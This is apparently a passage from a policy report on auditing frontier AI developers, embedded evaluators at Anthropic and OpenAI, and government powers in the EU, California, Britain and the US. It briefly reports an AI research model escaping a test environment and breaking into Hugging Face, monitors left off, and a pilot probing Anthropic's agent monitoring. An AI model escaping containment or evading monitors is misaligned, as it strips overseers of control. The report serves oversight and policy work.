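Outsiders usually have to take a developer's word that its tests are isolated and its monitors are running. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had not applied its monitors to its hacking evaluations, and a configuration mistake connected Anthropic's supposedly isolated tests to the internet. Testing the finished model could not have revealed either fault. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) makes this point about the Hugging Face incident. An external audit could find such faults because it gives an independent body access to the company's settings, records and staff.

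### What an external audit covers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims. The auditor also judges the company's systems and practices against relevant standards, using information the public can't see.

An evaluation might show that a model can build an exploit. An auditor would check whether the company knew this, what it decided to do, and whether the safeguard it announced is running. Certification is narrower. It confirms that a product met a fixed standard on the day somebody checked it, which works for a smoke alarm but not for a model that its developer keeps changing. A government inspector has a legal right to enter a company and can often impose penalties, whereas an auditor generally enters under a contract and can only report.

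Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a safeguard can fail even when each part of it works. For example, a model's filters might block every hacking request from customers, but staff could switch them off for an internal test and forget to turn on the monitoring. The audit would cover software, computing hardware and governance, and would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would need to see the inside of models, training processes, and records of the company's computing use and safety decisions, and they would also interview staff.

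Not every audit can go this deep, so the paper grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it for any developer whose systems are within a year of the leaders. They want the leading companies to reach Level 2 soon. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's own statements and assess the company's risks as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at Level 4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. For now, audits are therefore better at catching mistakes than deliberate deception.

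Companies in other industries already show confidential information to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers (security specialists hired to break into their systems), which offers some reassurance about secrecy. An AI company could let a few auditors read its most sensitive material on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* uses the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed because it had approved Enron's books, to show how much an auditor stakes on its reputation. But that risk did not stop Andersen from approving them. The United States then set up a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards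 would need government approval.

### How quickly an audit goes out of date

An audit of Anthropic in November 2025 would have listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the company's newest model. By the next annual audit, Anthropic had announced Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. If an annual audit takes three months, its oldest findings are 15 months old when the next report replaces them. If ability doubles every 4.2 months, it grows about twelvefold in that time.

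Even the quicker reviews have lagged behind the models. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research. It covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month before the review came out. METR's next review of this kind covered Anthropic's models as of July 15 and was published 16 weeks after that date, long enough for ability to grow by more than 80%.

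The May review was still useful, because findings about a company's reasoning stay relevant longer than findings about a model. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, and it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. A company that fixes a badly designed survey benefits in every later report on any model.

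Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding automatically if any assumption stops being true. Auditors would check slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, review major changes as they happen, and use software to monitor whatever changes daily. But Anthropic rewrites its safety framework so often that governance may need more frequent checks than Brundage and colleagues expect.

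### Audits, monitoring and embedded evaluators

| Approach | What it is good at finding | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic audit | Poor reasoning and weak decision procedures | Changes after the auditors leave |
| Continuous automated monitoring | Altered settings or behaviour, within hours | Human misjudgments, and anything nobody set it to watch |
| Embedded evaluators | Gaps that nobody knew to ask about | Anything outside their access, or beyond what a small team can examine |

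An automated check for internet access from test environments might have caught Anthropic's configuration mistake on the first day. It wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's on-call staff from advising in June that the run continue. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's, might have questioned that advice.

OpenAI's own employees had access and missed the danger, so access alone would not have been enough. An outside evaluator's advantage would have been a specific duty to look for it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators check whether monitors cover all the important activity of a company's internal agents and whether staff follow up on alerts properly. At OpenAI, both the monitoring coverage and the follow-up on alerts failed.

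The best evidence that embedding works comes from a small pilot in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI that summer offers less favourable evidence. The investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and there were so many records that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

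Periodic reviews can at least cover more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in one month-long assessment of the agents they use internally for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR scheduled the assessment for a fixed period rather than around any company's release, so no launch date limited the testing.

Charnock and colleagues favour continuous assessment by embedded evaluators, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and a special investigation after a serious incident. At current growth rates, model ability would rise by almost two-thirds between quarterly reports. But an embedded evaluator can warn the company before the next report, so public reporting can be slower than the safety work.

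### From pledges to arrangements

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic in September to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, whatever its competitors did. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei sees this as the first step towards pacing, because nobody can trust a promise to slow down without a way to check it. Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge for OpenAI, and the White House accord later that month committed its signatories to using outside auditors or evaluators.

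By mid-October, a team from METR had started work at Anthropic under the new arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and office space. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. METR will publish its own findings. Anthropic cannot veto them but can remove information in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

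METR's first large assessment since the pledge does not test those terms, because it began in August under broader ones that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included some fifteen interviews. That is roughly nine times the labour of the March pilot. Anthropic redacted heavily, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers progress faster. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers where the gaps are, but they still have to trust METR's judgment about the redacted evidence.

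OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. The other two agreements are with Transluce, which also evaluates models, and Goodfire, which studies their internal workings.

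In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI offers evaluators "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, depending on what it thinks each evaluation needs. An evaluator with access to only one training run can't follow a suspicion into other systems, as an employee could.

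### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Both can read internal documents, talk to staff and notice problems that nobody has reported. Charnock and colleagues find similar on-site access in nuclear power, meat production and drug manufacturing.

The comparison with bank supervisors fails because METR lacks their authority. A bank supervisor has access by law, so the bank cannot withdraw it, and the government can punish the bank. METR has access because Anthropic granted it. In a polemical blog post, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) calls the comparison a malicious lie. Nothing in the public record supports the charge of malice, and Amodei also wants governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies. But Gyges is right that a regulator is in a very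 different position from an evaluator the company invited when they find something the company wants to keep doing.

### Anthropic's proposal for a law

Anthropic (2026) had already published a framework for legislation in June that would require some companies to hire evaluators. It would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

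Each of these developers would have to begin regularly engaging at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the company's most capable models and question the company. It would then publish a review stating whether the report gave enough information, its reasoning was sound and its conclusions were right. This is less access than METR now has at Anthropic, because the proposal doesn't mention internal tools, monitoring records or a place in the office. An evaluator with this access could find a badly designed survey, but probably not a monitor that staff had forgotten to turn on.

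Developers would publish risk reports at least every six months, though Anthropic says they may need to do so more often if progress accelerates. A separate document, called a system card, would accompany any new model materially more capable in one of the risk areas.

Developers would have to report serious incidents to the government much sooner, within 15 days of discovery. The definition is narrow and covers only theft of a model's parameters, catastrophic harm, loss of control that injures or kills somebody, and deception by a model to evade its developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would have counted only if officials judged that it met the last condition. Even then, the deadline would not have sped anything up, because the slow part was discovering what had happened.

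Anthropic also addresses "evaluator shopping", the risk that companies will pick the least demanding evaluator. A government agency could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning, and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers. If one of five evaluators is lenient, a company that chooses its own can use that one for every review, but under random assignment it would get that one for only one review in five on average. This works only if there are several qualified evaluators, and Anthropic acknowledges that a mature group of them does not yet exist.

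### What state laws say about audits

Illinois has the clearest audit requirement. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with the act's rules on safety frameworks. The act also sets rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results.

The Illinois audit mainly checks whether a developer has published a safety framework and followed it, as required. A company with a vague or weak framework could pass while running serious risks. The annual schedule is less of a problem for this audit than for testing models, because the auditor is checking whether the company followed its framework over the past year.

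California passed two laws in 2026 that regulate AI auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency will bring together working groups to write standards for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits. Neither law appears to require developers to commission an audit, nor does California's earlier law on frontier models. New York's law doesn't require one either. Anthropic said its June framework would go further than both states' laws by requiring risk reports and independent evaluators.

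Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 requires a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for auditors, and Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. Illinois requires an annual audit, but California is still preparing to write the standards that auditors could use.

### Money, access, publication and dismissal

An evaluator is independent to the extent that the company can't influence its findings through money, access, control over publication or the threat of dismissal. The arrangements of autumn 2026 protect evaluators most against company control over publication and least against dismissal.

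METR accepts no payment from Anthropic, but it accepts free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis in the autumn assessment. Gyges objects that tokens are valuable, since they are what AI companies sell. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at the research organisation RAND, which got its money from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but concedes there is no proof the money was meant for METR. Such distant links seem less worrying than a direct fee. The social ties are closer. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

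Other evaluators have more obvious commercial ties. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also notes a report that Goodfire turned down a takeover offer of more than $5 billion from OpenAI, which counts in favour of its independence.

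More than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, have signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They say an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company and should never accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, so whether it meets the first condition depends on what other business it does with Anthropic.

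Companies still largely decide what access evaluators get. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators whatever access they ask for unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse. The company would have to explain any refusal to someone who can publish it.

The right to publish is stronger, though it varies. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove something merely because it is unflattering. But Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also weakens one of the main benefits of working on site, hearing what staff are worried about.

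METR's record suggests that evaluators will use these rights. METR published criticism of Anthropic's February evidence and doubts about the July models, which a captured evaluator probably wouldn't have done. These examples can't show what METR left out or how it would handle a finding that could cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

The risk of dismissal matters when an evaluator makes that kind of finding. No law obliges Anthropic to keep METR, and OpenAI can let Apollo's four months run out. Expelling a well-known evaluator would be embarrassing, especially after a public pledge, but declining to renew an agreement would attract much less attention. The Forum's signatories want funding that continues after an unwelcome report and protection from retaliatory lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues also propose letting evaluators take serious concerns past management to the board, or to a government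 body if the company's own governance fails. These measures would protect an evaluator's position less than a statutory right to stay.

### Too few auditors and no settled standards

METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, who doubts that more than a fraction of them evaluate models. If each of the Frontier Model Forum's six members had a team the size of the one at Anthropic, that would take 36 people. Audits also require specialists in computer security, biology and corporate governance, whom a single small nonprofit is unlikely to have.

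Accenture could supply enough evaluators. It and Anthropic would together invest an average of at least $400 million a year, 40 times the budget of the US government's testing centre. But half of that money would come from Anthropic, which Accenture evaluates. The fastest way to get more evaluators therefore tends to make them less independent. A common fund, which Anthropic included in its June proposal, would ease this conflict because developers would pay for evaluation without choosing their evaluators. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that small organisations work in consortia and that an accreditation scheme certify auditors at several levels.

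Training new auditors will take time, and the profession is unlikely to grow until companies have to hire them, so governments have reason to require audits before enough auditors exist. A law like the one in Illinois creates demand, and a requirement that covers only a few of the largest developers would not need hundreds of audit firms. Inexperienced auditors may approve whatever they see, so early checks on their work are important.

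Standards are just as scarce. In September, Anthropic wrote that there were none for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. NIST's general framework for managing AI risks dates from 2023 and is voluntary. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets terms for credible evaluation and has a few early users, including METR. It covers how evaluators work more than how safe a company has to be. Access may achieve little without good methods, and Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

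Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a way to start without an industry standard. The developer makes specific safety claims, and the evaluator tries to prove or disprove them. At OpenAI, for instance, Apollo will test the claim that training did not reward models for undermining the company's control. A developer can choose claims that are easy to prove, so evaluators would have to be free to say which important claims were missing.

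### Checking a claim about cyber safeguards

Suppose a developer claims that customers without vetted access cannot use its newest model to build a working exploit. The table lists what an auditor would have to establish to verify this claim.

| Question | Evidence needed | Available from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do without safeguards? | Tests of a version with its filters off | Only if the developer supplies one |
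| Can people get past the filters? | The auditor's own attempts, by skilled attackers | Mostly |
| Do the filters cover every route to the model? | A full list of products, their settings and traffic records | No |
| Who gets looser filters? | A sample of approved applications and records of use | No |
| What happens after an alert? | Alert logs, response times and interviews with staff on duty | No |

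The first test shows how much the filters contribute. If the model can't build exploits even without them, its failure to build exploits with the filters on isn't evidence that they work, and the claim could become false as soon as the model improves.

To test the filters, the auditor could send hacking requests chosen at random. If the filters block about 300 in a row, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such requests get through. But attackers keep trying until something works and then reuse it, so the auditor should also have experts search for a jailbreak and report how many hours they spent. Even an expert search has limits, as the long testing of Claude Fable 5 before its launch showed.

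How much traffic a filter covers can matter more than how well it works. Suppose a filter stops 99% of the harmful requests it screens, but 10% of all harmful requests go through an older product that it doesn't cover. Nearly 11% of harmful requests would then get through, yet an outsider who tests only the main product would measure a failure rate of 1%. The auditor needs the company's records to find the uncovered product, and should compare them with actual traffic in case the records are wrong.

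The last two questions depend mostly on the people who decide which applicants count as security professionals and those who act when a customer's requests look like an attack. An auditor could follow a few real alerts from the first warning to the final decision and ask the staff involved what they would have done if the alert had come in overnight.

If the audit finds no problems, the auditor's opinion should name the exact versions of the model and filters it covers, and it should lapse when the developer materially changes either. The opinion would not cover a stolen copy of the model, since a thief could run that without the filters. The auditor would have to examine the developer's protection against theft as a separate claim.

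## What governments can require and stop

METR and Apollo Research can work inside Anthropic and OpenAI only because the companies agreed to it. A legislature can replace such agreements with legal duties. It can let officials demand information from developers, get access to models to test them, set standards, penalise developers that break the rules, or stop a model's training or release. These powers depend on each other. For example, officials who can impose fines but can't demand information may learn of a violation only when a journalist or whistleblower reveals it.

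The table shows what four governments could do to a frontier developer in December 2026 without its consent.

| Power | United States (federal) | California | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | No dedicated power | Yes, on safety plans and serious incidents | No dedicated power | Yes |
| Get access to a model | No | No | No | Yes |
| Set standards | Voluntary only | Companies write their own and must follow them | None for frontier models | Yes |
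| Penalise | Only under older laws | Yes | Only under older laws, mostly for harmful uses | Yes |
| Stop training or release | Release only, through export controls | No | No | Release only |

None of the four has a law designed to stop a developer from training a model. That is a serious gap, because a model can do harm before anyone releases it, as OpenAI's research model did in July.

### Powers the European Union has begun to use

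The European Union has the broadest powers, but they took effect slowly. The AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models applied a year later, and the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. If ability doubles every 4.2 months, it grows about fiftyfold over those two years.

According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the powers that took effect that day let the Commission demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order a company to correct a problem or withdraw the model (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600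 million. The Act also covers companies based outside the EU if they supply the European market. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks that include cybersecurity and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked how developers of the most advanced models protect them from theft, how much access outside evaluators get, and how the developers monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send another request and then fine the company for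 ignoring it.

The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's break-ins, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It had decided that the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. But it may lack authority over what happened. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape a test environment, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. One of the two OpenAI models was already public, so the Commission may have a stronger case over it than over the research model, which was mainly responsible.

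As far as public reports show, the Commission has not yet compelled access to a model, ordered one off the market or fined a developer. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about as many as METR employs. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog. The AI Office has since opened channels for whistleblowers, for complaints from the public, and for companies that build on other developers' models, any of which could give it earlier warning.

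### California and "trust but verify"

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, about three months after the governor signed it. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send summaries to the state of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models.

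A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the reasoning behind this approach. The companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims about the risks and how well their practices work. The law is meant to ease the evidence dilemma by producing information that later laws can use. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

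So far, California relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they do. Officials can penalise a company that breaks its own framework, but they have little to enforce if the company follows a weak one. They also have no right to test the model themselves. Ziosi acknowledges that the state needs stronger evaluation and assessment, and needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The state has not yet decided how detailed frameworks should be or how officials should sort through incident reports.

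The definition of an incident is about as narrow as the one in Anthropic's proposed federal law, so the Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified. The 15-day deadline would not have exposed it sooner either, because the 15 days start only when the developer discovers the incident.

A penalty of one million dollars is trivial to a company seeking tens of billions from investors. Such a company would probably worry more about public embarrassment or losing government contracts, but both depend on officials finding the violation.

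### Britain's missing powers

Britain has less legal power over frontier models than the EU or California, although it knows more about them than most governments do. Its AI Security Institute needs a developer's agreement to test a model before release. British regulators act on particular uses of AI. Computer Weekly reports that the communications regulator Ofcom and the data protection and equality regulators have no power to approve or refuse new AI products in advance.

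The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on November 18, 2026, lists ten gaps in this system. The table sorts them by the power that would fill each one.

| Power | Gaps the committee names |
|---|---|
| Demand information | No mandatory incident reporting; too little protection for whistleblowers |
| Get access to a model | No statutory right of access; no independent verification of safety claims |
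| Set standards | No definition of acceptable harms and risks; weak controls on internal use, training and containment; no required safety evidence before release; weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
| Penalise | Inadequate liability and redress |
| Stop training or release | No power to restrict or halt deployment |

Four of the ten gaps concern standards, which suggests that a right of access alone would achieve little. Even if the institute could test any model, it would still need a rule defining which results were unacceptable, and somebody would need the authority to act on them. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety.

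A British statutory right of access to models would have helped only partly in September, when the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from British testers. The request had no legal force, so a British statute would at least have given developers a reason to refuse it. But most leading developers are based in the United States or China, so Britain could enforce such a right mainly as a condition of selling models in Britain. The EU already regulates foreign companies in this way.

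The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee investigated AI security risks quickly, but parliamentary committees can only make recommendations. It began hearing evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees on October 13, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), and published its findings 36 days later. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that no single body coordinates AI regulation. It gave the government two months to respond, which is longer than the Commons committee took to investigate and report.

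Ministers have moved closer to legislating but have not committed to a particular law. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary". The government was considering how to identify serious AI incidents and near misses, and a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was already in the House of Lords.

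On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and AI for good (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Transparency and independent verification match gaps on the committee's list. Burnham said that more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. He also quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute, which warned, with great uncertainty, that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He presented the four principles as the start of an international conversation, to continue when Britain takes over the G20 presidency, and did not announce a new power to stop a release.

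### Washington's voluntary agreements and blunt tools

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has no more legal power over developers than its British counterpart. It tests models under voluntary agreements, and it can't block a model that does badly. The review process under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary as well.

The federal government has some older powers that work quickly. It used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within three days of their launch. It can also refuse to buy a product, which takes no new legislation. Neither power suits every danger, because export controls restrict who may use a model without setting a safety standard, and a ban on government purchases leaves every other customer free to buy.

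Members of Congress have proposed dedicated powers over AI. In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, which implies funding of roughly $100 million a year for the testing centre, ten times its current budget. On September 24, Senators Schatz and Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). The bill would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A year-long violation could cost about $91 million, far more than California's maximum for a single violation.

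Bills that the current Congress has not passed will lapse in January 2027, when the Congress elected in November takes office. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, but a new law will need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. President Trump told companies in September to police themselves, so it may be hard to get his approval for a government power to block releases. Duties to publish safety plans and report incidents look more likely, because three states already have them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, finds that the House draft and OpenAI's own proposal broadly agree on incident reporting. There is likely to be more disagreement over whether federal law should override state law.

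### Writing law that can change quickly

Once officials have a power, they can use it within days or weeks, as the export order and the EU's requests showed. Most of the delay comes from passing the law and working out its details. Legislators can reduce that delay in several ways, each shortening a different part of the oversight cycle.

With a broad duty in place, the legislature does not have to legislate again every time the technology changes. The Commons committee suggests a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Under it, a developer whose agents escaped from a test could be liable even if no rule mentioned test environments. But the developer would know less about what the duty required until an agency issued guidance or a court decided a case.

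Leaving the details to an agency can also just shift the delay from the legislature to the agency. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Khan notes that four years later the United States still had no settled definition of an incident that operators must report. Legislators could avoid this by writing a provisional definition into the statute that applies until the agency replaces it.

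Technical standards can change faster if they are not written into law. The EU uses a code of practice for general-purpose models, completed in July 2025, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, though they may comply in some other way. A new hacking test could therefore be added to the code without a vote in the European Parliament. In the United States, an agency that revises binding rules generally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give its reasons. This slows revision but lets outsiders see when a company is trying to weaken a test.

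Emergency powers let decisions take effect sooner, but June's unexplained export order showed that they also need limits. A statute could let officials suspend a model for, say, 30 days if they gave the developer written reasons, and require a court or an independent panel to approve any extension. At the 4.2-month doubling time, frontier ability would grow by about a fifth during the suspension. The developer would lose a month of sales, a substantial cost if the officials were wrong.

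An expiry date forces a legislature to check whether a law still works, but it can also remove a useful law by accident. In September 2025, a US law that protected companies when they shared information about cyber threats expired because Congress had not renewed it. Congress revived it about six weeks later. Legislators could avoid this by putting the expiry date only on the parts that go out of date. A threshold based on computing power or a test score could lapse after a year, while the duty to test and the power to stop a release stayed in force.

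### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal legislation on June 2, seven weeks before it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. In the blueprint, OpenAI asks Congress to build on the laws in California, New York and Illinois, override state laws that address the same frontier risks, and make the testing centre (then called CAISI) a permanent institution. Once the centre had enough expertise and staff, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release.

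The evaluation would be mandatory, but the centre could not block a release, even if the model failed. It could recommend safeguards, and the developer would publish the findings and explain its response. If the centre missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan argues that this makes the requirement weakest when the centre is busiest.

Staffing limits how many models the centre can evaluate. Suppose five developers each release six models a year that need testing, and the centre's only team takes four weeks to test each one. The team can evaluate 13 of the 30, and the other 17 go on sale without a completed evaluation. Khan suggests either matching the centre's funding to its workload or giving it a limited extension when it misses a deadline. An extension seems the better safeguard because nobody can predict the workload years ahead. It would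 need a firm end date so that an understaffed centre couldn't delay a release indefinitely.

Khan's other main concern is that California's law would disappear before its replacement worked. Congress could override state laws on the day it passed the bill, but the new tests, definitions and auditors would take years to develop. Congress could prevent this gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty took effect.

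The blueprint also leaves important terms undefined, including "severe risk", which its evaluation and whistleblower rules depend on. Its incident reporting would cover only deployed models, so it would have missed the research model mainly responsible for July's break-in. A separate provision partly makes up for this by requiring periodic independent assessments of internal monitoring and of highly capable models used internally. Such an assessment might have found the missing monitors, if it had taken place in time.

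Khan questions whether private assessors are the right choice. There are about five frontier developers, so the government could do the assessments itself, which might be faster and would avoid having companies pay their own examiners. But the centre would first need far more money and staff than it has now.

### Microsoft's proposal

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, goes further. It also calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, but proposes using the results to help decide which models may proceed and under what safeguards. It would also limit autonomous AI research, in which AI systems build more capable successors without meaningful human oversight. The limits would tighten as autonomy, capability and risk increased, but people could continue to direct research with AI's help.

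Microsoft also wants legislatures to create powers now for dangers that may appear later. Officials would start with milder measures, such as demanding information, ordering tests or setting conditions on deployment. If those weren't enough, they could restrict a developer's access to computing power or impose stronger public control. Restricting computing power could stop training as well as release, which none of the powers in the first table was designed to do.

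This would save a legislature from having to pass a law during an emergency. It would also give officials options between making a voluntary request and switching a model off for everyone. The weakness is the trigger for each step, which invites misuse if it is vague and can go out of date if it is precise. A legislature could reduce both problems by defining the harm in the statute and letting an agency update the test for it.

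Microsoft sells computing power and develops AI models, so it would be both a regulated company and a gatekeeper for others. It recommends that governments build on standards emerging in industry while keeping authority over the important decisions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft now support mandatory testing of the most capable models. However, OpenAI would leave the release decision with the developer, while Anthropic would let the government block a release.

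### Overreach

Opponents of new powers worry that regulation will slow a valuable industry and help foreign competitors. In a House of Lords debate in June (Parallel Parliament, 2026), one speaker said that Britain was afraid of impeding growth and that regulation had damaged innovation in Europe. The speaker still favoured regulating AI because they believed regulation and growth were compatible. British regulators have said that they are short of money and staff, not legal powers, which might suggest that the country needs no new law.

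Those regulators can deal with an employer that uses a biased hiring tool, but the break-in at Hugging Face happened before any customer used the research model. oliritchie's blog post *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* adds that regulating a few developers directly could reduce the total regulatory burden. A single rule could require a frontier company to make its model resistant to jailbreaks. Without it, several regulators might impose overlapping rules on thousands of businesses that can't change the model. This argument works best for security flaws in the model itself, because a hospital would still need rules about how its doctors use the model's answers.

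A president could already use control over releases for political ends without a new law. A statute requiring published reasons, time limits and access to the courts would constrain officials more than the current arrangement does.

### Rules that harden too early

A legislature that acts now may fix the wrong rules in place, and Europe's experience offers some support for this worry. The EU postponed many of the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, before they had applied to anyone, partly because the technical standards were not ready. But the Commission still began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, so legislators can postpone the parts that aren't ready without giving up the rest.

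The danger also differs between the five powers. A right to demand information is unlikely to become harmful as models change, and it produces the evidence needed for better rules, but a fixed test score can become useless within months. Legislatures can therefore reasonably create powers to demand information and access now and leave detailed standards to a process they can revise. They would also have to create the power to stop a release before it is needed, because they can't count on passing a law in the weeks between a bad test result and a launch.

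### Capture by the largest companies

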